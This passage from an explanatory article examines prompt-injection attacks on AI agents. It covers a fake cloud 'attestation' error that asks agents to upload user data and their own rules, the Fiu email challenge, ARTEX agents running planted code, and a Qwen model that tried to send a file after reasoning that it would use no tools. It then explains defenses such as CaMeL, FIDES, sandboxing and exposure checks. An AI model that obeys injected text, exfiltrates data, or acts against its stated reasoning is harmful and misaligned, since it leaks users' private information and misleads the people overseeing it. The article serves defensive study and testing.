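The rates from this experiment may overstate or understate how often agents would have obeyed the attestation request. They could be too high because Xie and colleagues adapted their text to each agent, using what they had learned from its system prompt, whereas Alibaba Cloud sent a general text with a few details specific to Claude Code. They could be too low because running an unknown program is more obviously dangerous than listing tools, so a model that always refused to run the program might still list its tools.

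One of their cases shows how hard it can be to correct a model that has accepted a false explanation. An older version of Claude Code used a smaller model to check the command before running it, and the smaller model flagged the command as an injection. Sonnet 4.5 treated the warning as a false alarm and ran the command.

凤凰网's *Claude Code被轻易攻破，仅需一个假工具* (2026) reports that the software-testing conference ISSTA accepted the study. Its headline, which means roughly that one fake tool easily broke Claude Code, was true only of the older version, but ten attempts are too few to establish that the newer one is safe. An agent that obeyed a quarter of the time would still go ten attempts without obeying in about one of every 18 experiments.

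### Six thousand emails and no leak

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge that drew many more attempts. Anyone could email Irarrázaval's assistant, Fiu, and try to make it reveal the contents of a file called `secrets.env`. Fiu used the agent software OpenClaw and the model Claude Opus 4.6. A few lines in its system prompt forbade it to reveal credentials, run commands or send data elsewhere in response to anything in an email. It also had instructions not to reply to emails, though it could, so getting any reply was part of the challenge.

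More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, but the secret never leaked. Some senders posed as an administrator or claimed that an emergency or a compliance audit required the file, and one wrote as Fiu's future self.

How low a failure rate does this imply? Suppose that every email had the same small chance *p* of success and that the attempts were independent, meaning that the result of one told you nothing about the next. The chance that a single email fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 6,000 fail is (1 − *p*)^6000. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with no leak, set this equal to 5%:

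(1 − *p*)^6000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/6000) ≈ 0.0005

The upper limit is 0.05%, or one success in 2,000 emails. If the true rate had been any higher, a challenge of this size would have produced at least one leak more than 95% of the time. Statisticians estimate this limit as roughly 3 divided by *n* after *n* independent attempts without a success.

The emails were far from independent, however. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes, and a model that rejects the first will probably reject the rest. Fiu also read the emails in batches at first, and obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more suspicious of everything after them. Irarrázaval had to change the setup so that Fiu read each email without the others in view. Around the 500th email, Fiu noted in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. Some people also wrote to congratulate it on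 the attention the challenge was getting.

Large collections of attacks often have this problem. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large haul from a test may consist of one attack repeated many times. Many of Irarrázaval's 2,000 participants probably tried the same well-known tricks. Nobody knows how many independent attempts the emails amounted to, but the limit depends heavily on the answer:

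| Number of independent attempts | Highest likely success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| 6,000, one for each email | 0.05% |
| 2,000, one for each person | 0.15% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 3% |

If the emails contained only 100 distinct ideas, the challenge's result would be compatible with a rate as high as the one OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Sol, so the two results may conflict much less than they seem to.

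### Why an error message is a harder test than an email

Fiu was instructed not to reply to emails, so ignoring one was both the safest response and the correct one. But an agent that ignored the attestation request would have left its user's task unfinished, unless it found another way to get the information.

Fiu's rules also covered the situation almost exactly. They mentioned email content, and the file Fiu had to protect had "secrets" in its name. Irarrázaval could see in the model's reasoning that it kept referring to those rules. A coding agent's instructions may not cover a cloud provider asking for the name of a model, and its developer can't simply forbid it to act on error messages. Fiu's senders were also strangers, while the attestation request came from a company the user had a contract with.

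The participants were at a disadvantage, though, because they hardly ever learned how Fiu had reacted. Irarrázaval considers an exchange of 20 emails more dangerous than 20 separate attempts and would let Fiu answer everyone if he could afford it, but the challenge had already cost him more than $500 in model use. A server can answer each of an agent's requests and adjust its next message to what the agent has just done. The reports about Alibaba Cloud describe one fixed text, but a provider that wanted the data badly enough could adapt its messages in this way.

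Irarrázaval suspects that smaller or less capable models would have done worse than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic trained to resist prompt injection. He ended the challenge less worried about such attacks, but still wouldn't give an agent unlimited permissions. His challenge is good evidence that a strong model with clear rules can protect an obvious secret from strangers, but much weaker evidence about a case like the attestation request, where a trusted service asks for ordinary-looking details.

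### From one agent to thousands

A low compliance rate per attempt protects a single user better than it protects all users together. If each of *n* independent agents complies with probability *p*, the chance that none complies is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to the limit from the email challenge, to a rate ten times as high, and to OpenAI's figure for indirect injection. None of these is a measured rate for the attestation request.

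| Chance that one agent complies | At least one of 100 agents | At least one of 1,000 | At least one of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 99% | Almost certain |
| 2.87% | 95% | Almost certain | Almost certain |

At a rate of 2.87%, a provider would have an even chance of getting at least one answer if it sent the text to 24 agents. With 10,000 agents, it could expect about 287 answers, compared with five at the lowest rate. A large provider could reach that many agents just by adding the text to an error message that its customers often see. The single public report suggests that Alibaba Cloud's text reached far fewer.

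The formula again assumes independence, and agents are more alike than people are. Thousands of developers use the same coding agent with the same model, and an error message shows all of them the same text. Suppose that 1,000 agents receive a text with a 3% chance of success. If their decisions are independent, about 30 will comply, and at least one almost certainly will. At the opposite extreme, all 1,000 use one model, and the text either works on that model every time or never does. The average is still 30, but there is a 97% chance that no data leaves any user's computer and a 3% chance that all 1,000 agents send it.

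Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, because their tasks, instructions and permission settings differ and a model can respond differently to the same text each time. The more uniform agents are, the less a week without trouble under one error message helps predict how they will respond to the next message. If a provider changes a few sentences, or an AI company releases a new version of its model, many agents may obey a text that hardly any obeyed before.

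## What protects users whose agents call outside services?

The attestation request could do harm only if the text reached the model, the model accepted it as part of the job, and the agent then collected the data and sent it to the address under `/secure/`. Most common defenses interrupt only one of these four steps, and some would have let the request through. The most reliable defenses don't depend on the model's judgment.

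### Marking tool output as untrusted

A harness can wrap everything a tool returns in a label that marks the text as data and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. In this case the model would have received the label and the 7,153 bytes together, and which one it followed would have depended on the model. Written rules take almost no effort to add and can work well with a strong model. Irarrázaval gave his email assistant only four rules, and it never leaked its secret.

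An attacker can forge the label if it is ordinary text. *Day 10｜45 次提示注入* (cyt0809, 2026) demonstrates this with a small assistant that puts one tag before the developer's rules and another before the visitor's message. A visitor can type the developer's tag too. The paper also gives two different pairs of developer and visitor text that produce exactly the same 79 characters when joined, so nothing in the result shows where the visitor's text begins. A harness can avoid this problem by using a new random tag for every reply, or reserved tokens that typed text can't produce. These mark where the data start, but they don't prevent the model from following instructions in the data.

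Marking tool output as untrusted reportedly failed to protect ARTEX, a security-testing framework that Cornelißen says took this approach. He appears to mean the test described in *ARTEX, go hack yourself* (Joensen, 2026). The agent, which used the model GLM-5.3, first recognized a planted script as a possible trap and refused to run it. After more misleading replies from the server, it ran the script, giving Joensen control of its working environment. This single documented run shows that marking can fail, but not how often.

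A second set of tests suggests that marking also covers too little, because an attack can work without giving the agent any instructions. *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company NebuSec planted eight direct injection prompts for ARTEX, and the agent acted on none of them. Yet it ran NebuSec's code in 33 of 36 runs when the code was part of ordinary work, such as copying a software project or loading a backup.

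Users can also undo the protection with their own prompts. In tests that Andrews reports, Claude models running in Claude Code found injected headers and ignored them by default, but complied in seven of nine runs when the prompt gave the site authority to direct them. For the same reason, telling an agent to "do whatever the error message says until the query works" would be risky.

### Filtering the reply before the model reads it

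Andrews argues that the defense should start with the tool that fetches a response, because that tool determines which parts the model gets. A developer could put a small program between the CLI and the agent to pass on only the fields a normal reply contains. For a failed call, it might forward the error code and drop the message. The agent would then have learned that its query had failed with `CLIENT_UNCLASSIFIED`, but would not have seen the instructions about what to collect and where to send it.

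Withholding error messages from the agent also deprives it of legitimate repair hints. A compromise could be to forward short messages with known error codes to the agent and show everything else only to the user. A 7,153-byte message with an unknown code would then be withheld from the agent because of both its length and its code.

Another option is to scan the text for prompt injection, as Alibaba Cloud's *Using AgentSecCore* describes. But a scanner has to recognize an injection by its wording, and it could miss the attestation request, which was worded like a technical requirement. A filter that admits only expected fields doesn't depend on the wording.

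### Permission prompts

If the harness requires approval for every command, the user can stop the agent while it collects the data and again before it sends them. Cornelißen advises treating it as a warning sign when an agent asks to read its own configuration or upload something during a cloud query.

The warning is easy to miss. A developer who has approved dozens of harmless queries in an hour may approve `git config user.email` without thinking, and many developers let all `git` commands run without approval. The last approval prompt might show a POST to an Alibaba Cloud address with the data in a separate file, which the user would have to open to see the email address and the agent's rules. The request also included an instruction to repeat the agent's original query, so the upload could have looked like another attempt at the same task.

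Permission prompts also protect users only if the harness uses them. A third team, Café Security Research, read ARTEX's source code and found that ARTEX skipped the approval step for every agent. The team also found that ARTEX enforced its target limits in its own records but not on the commands that agents ran.

### Limits on files and variables

A developer can keep an agent from sending local data by preventing it from reading that data. The developer can run the agent under a separate user account that has no access to personal settings, and give it only the environment variables it needs. On a Mac or Linux computer, `env -i` starts a program with only the variables listed in the command.

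The operating system has to enforce the limits on file access. If a harness only blocks its own file-reading tool from opening `~/.claude/settings.json`, the agent can still print the file with a shell command.

Such limits would have stopped the collection of some items but not others, depending on where the agent finds them:

| Item | Where the agent finds it | What could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
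| Login name and Git email | Operating system and Git settings | A separate account with neutral settings |
| Model setting | Environment variable or settings file | A short list of variables and a blocked file, unless the system prompt also names the model |
| Repository address | The project's Git data | Running cloud queries outside the project folder |
| Cloud region and instance ID | The rented server's metadata service | Blocking that service's internal address |
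| Public IP address | An outside website | Nothing useful, since the server already sees the address it replies to |
| Agent's name, task, rules and tools | The context window | No limit on files or variables |

The last row contains the most revealing items. A developer can reduce their exposure by giving cloud queries to a second agent whose prompt holds only the query and one tool. That agent would have little to disclose if it obeyed the attestation request.

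### Lists of allowed domains

Companies often restrict an agent's network access to a list of approved domains, which stops it from sending data to servers not on the list. Cornelißen points out that this would have failed at the final step here, because the return address was on Alibaba Cloud's own domain. An agent that is allowed to query Alibaba Cloud must be able to reach `aliyuncs.com`.

Approving all of `aliyuncs.com` is also risky because Alibaba Cloud customers' storage has addresses under that domain. An outsider could rent storage there and use it to collect stolen data.

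A narrower proxy rule that permitted only the few operations the task needs, and rejected a POST to any other path, would have worked. The proxy would have to decrypt the traffic first, though, because TLS hides the path as well as the content. Restricting the commands the agent can run is usually simpler. If the harness allows `aliyun ecs describe-instances` and a few similar queries, but no general program for making web requests, the agent has no way to send the form. Cornelißen wants harnesses to go further and allow file access and outgoing connections only when the user's task calls for them, never because of a request in a tool's output.

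### Short-lived credentials with narrow rights

Temporary credentials expire after a set time, often an hour, and narrow credentials permit only certain actions. Palo Alto Networks' *Alibaba Cloud security model and authentication* describes how the company's security product connects to customers' Alibaba Cloud accounts with read-only permissions and stores no permanent keys. The product authenticates through a trusted login service and receives temporary credentials in exchange.

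Narrow credentials would not have stopped the attestation request at any step. The published list of demands did not include a cloud key, and the text came back even without one. But if a careless search had exposed an access key, narrow credentials would have limited the damage. A read-only key that expires within the hour is much less useful to whoever receives it than a permanent administrator key.

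The CLI's AI Mode is no substitute, because by Alibaba Cloud's own account it leaves permissions unchanged.

### Running the agent in an isolated environment

A sandbox separates a program from the rest of the computer. Developers often use a container as the sandbox, which has its own files and processes. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) recommends a new sandbox for every task, with no secrets inside and restricted network access.

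ARTEX shows why a container's contents matter. NebuSec's code ran with full rights inside a container that also held the operator's passwords and keys. Neither NebuSec nor Joensen showed a way to escape to the underlying computer, but an attacker could have taken the keys without escaping.

A sandbox can also stop data at the network. In Cohere's test of a Qwen model, the attempted upload to Beijing failed because the sandbox had no outside connection. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026), the model had just written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. Cohere saw this behavior in fewer than one call in 100,000, but at 10 million agent turns a week, that could still mean up to 100 cases. Cohere also had the model continue the beginning of its own command hundreds of times, and in 23% to 36% of the continuations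 it tried to contact `169.254.169.254`, the usual address of a rented server's metadata service. A sandbox should normally block that address, because the service can provide credentials as well as the region and instance ID.

ZengLeiPro's agent needed to connect to Alibaba Cloud, so blocking that connection completely was impossible. In a fresh container, an agent that obeyed the prompt would have found a meaningless login name and no personal Git settings, but it could still have written its task, rules and tools into the form.

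### CaMeL: a plan that the reply can't change

To protect what is already in the context window, the model that holds it must not read the hostile text. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described a system built on this idea, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It divides the work among three parts:

- The planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that carries it out. It never sees the content that tools return.
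- The quarantined model reads untrusted text when a step requires understanding it, for example to find a date in an email. It has no tools and must return its answer in a fixed format.
- The interpreter is ordinary software. It runs the program line by line, records where every value came from, and checks each tool call against security rules.

For a request to list the running servers, the program might look like this, in simplified form:

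```
servers = list_servers(region="cn-hangzhou")
running = [s.name for s in servers if s.status == "Running"]
print(running)
```

The planning model writes all three lines before the program contacts Alibaba Cloud. If the server returns the attestation request, the interpreter gets an error instead of a list, and the program stops. CaMeL can report the failed step to the planning model so that the model can try another plan, but it withholds error text from untrusted sources. The planning model therefore has the user's task and its own rules but never receives the server's request for them.

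Suppose instead that the service hid the same text in a server's description and the user had asked for a summary of all descriptions. The quarantined model would have to read the text, which might well deceive it. The summary could then be wrong or contain a request to the user, but the quarantined model can't run `git config` or send a POST request, and the program contains no line that does either.

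The record of where values came from matters when a plan legitimately handles private data and also sends something out. CaMeL attaches labels to each value *v*, which can be written as a set of sources *S*(*v*) and a set of permitted readers *R*(*v*). If a program combines *a* and *b* into a new value *c*, then

*S*(*c*) = *S*(*a*) ∪ *S*(*b*) and *R*(*c*) = *R*(*a*) ∩ *R*(*b*).

Combined data keeps the sources of both parts, but only readers allowed to see both parts may read it. If only the user may read the Git email address, but both the user and Alibaba Cloud may read a server's name, then only the user may read a message containing both. When the program tries to send that message to Alibaba Cloud, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user. A list of allowed domains can't enforce this distinction because it specifies only destinations.

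Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel booking, with 629 attack cases. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defense. It also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, which makes it slower and more expensive.

CaMeL's guarantees depend on security rules that somebody has to write for every tool. Data can escape if the rules are too loose, but if they are too strict, the user gets constant questions and may start approving everything. CaMeL also can't ensure that the information a tool returns is true, so a dishonest server could still return an invented list of servers.

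A larger difficulty is that coding agents often can't plan in advance. A survey of storage, virtual machines, databases and billing suits CaMeL because the agent knows at the start what to query. An agent fixing a failing test must read the error before deciding which file to change. AgentDojo's office tasks give little indication of how much of that work an agent could still do under CaMeL.

### Designs since CaMeL

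Researchers have tried to relax the fixed plan while keeping the separation. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft introduced FIDES in their 2025 paper *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Its planning model chooses each step after the previous one, as in an ordinary agent, but the system stores untrusted results in variables that the model can pass to tools without reading. The model can read a variable if necessary, but the system then treats its later decisions as untrusted and can refuse risky calls. An agent using FIDES could therefore read the attestation request and still be unable to send the form. The rules would have to allow harmless retries, or one odd error message would end the session.

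Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected six such approaches in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, also from 2025. Each limits what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text, which makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, published by Foerster and colleagues in January 2026, applied the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model writes a complete plan with alternative branches before it sees the screen. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, so it lost much more than CaMeL did on office tasks. The branches also create a new weakness, because an attacker can change what appears on the screen to push the agent into one that the user's situation doesn't call for. If a cloud agent's plan had a branch such as "if access is denied, log in again", a false error could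 trigger the login. The attestation form would still fail unless the plan had a branch for answering questionnaires.

### How to check for exposure

Anyone whose agents used cloud CLIs around the time of the incident can check their records for the text. Cornelißen recommends searching agent transcripts, shell history and proxy logs from late November onward for `CLIENT_UNCLASSIFIED`, `attestation` and `/secure/`. The search should also cover sessions that didn't involve Alibaba Cloud, because James Kettle received the same text from another website. Nobody has confirmed a link between the two cases.

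Transcripts are the best place to start, since they contain both the tool output and the commands that followed. Claude Code normally saves them under `~/.claude/projects` and Codex under `~/.codex/sessions`. On a Mac or Linux computer, this command searches both:

```
grep -rnE 'CLIENT_UNCLASSIFIED|attestation|/secure/' ~/.claude/projects ~/.codex/sessions
```

The error code is the most useful of the three terms because "attestation" also appears in ordinary software documentation and many websites have a path called `/secure/`. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, so users should copy those from the end of November before then. Agents that ran on build servers or in containers may have left their transcripts there, or left none.

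Shell history may not include an agent's commands, because shells usually save only commands that a person types. A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic records that a computer contacted `aliyuncs.com` but not the path, so searching its logs for `/secure/` will find nothing even if the agent sent the data.

### What to do after a hit

A hit proves only that the text reached the agent. The next step is to read what the agent did afterwards:

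1. Stop the agent if it is still running and keep a copy of the transcript.
2. Look for commands that read environment variables, `.claude/settings.json`, the Git settings or the metadata service.
3. Look for a POST to an address under `/secure/`, and find the exact data it contained. A script or file that the agent wrote shortly before may hold them.
4. Replace every password, access key and token that the agent sent, including any token inside the repository address.
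5. Tell the employer or client whose project the data reveal, and ask whoever runs the receiving server what it stored and whether it will delete it.

Even if the agent read the data but sent no POST, the user may still need to replace some credentials. Everything a command prints enters the conversation, which the harness sends to the company that runs the model unless the model runs locally. An access key that appeared in a list of environment variables has therefore left the computer and is also in the saved transcript, so it is safest to replace it.

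An email address or a system prompt is harder to replace. The owner can remove internal names and other confidential details from the agent's instructions, and staff should be wary of messages that mention a project or tool only colleagues ought to know about.

Andrews advises companies to set alerts on what an agent does after it fetches something, because alerts on suspicious words produce many false alarms. An agent that lists servers, then reads Git settings, then uploads data would stand out whatever the error message said.

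### Testing one's own harness

Kettle advises trying such responses on one's own harness. A developer can do this safely in a disposable container by replacing the CLI with a small script that returns similar text. The container should hold invented data, such as a Git email address that exists nowhere else, and the text should ask the agent to send the data to an address the developer owns. If the invented email address arrives there, the agent obeyed the text and no other defense stopped it.

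The developer should run the test with the agent's normal model, instructions and permission settings, and repeat it after each update. Even if thirty independent runs produce no leak, the true leak rate could still be nearly 10%. It also makes sense to vary the text, such as by asking for a single harmless detail first or hiding the demand in what looks like a routine login step. The ARTEX agent ignored all eight of NebuSec's plain instructions, so a developer who had tested only those would have thought it safe.
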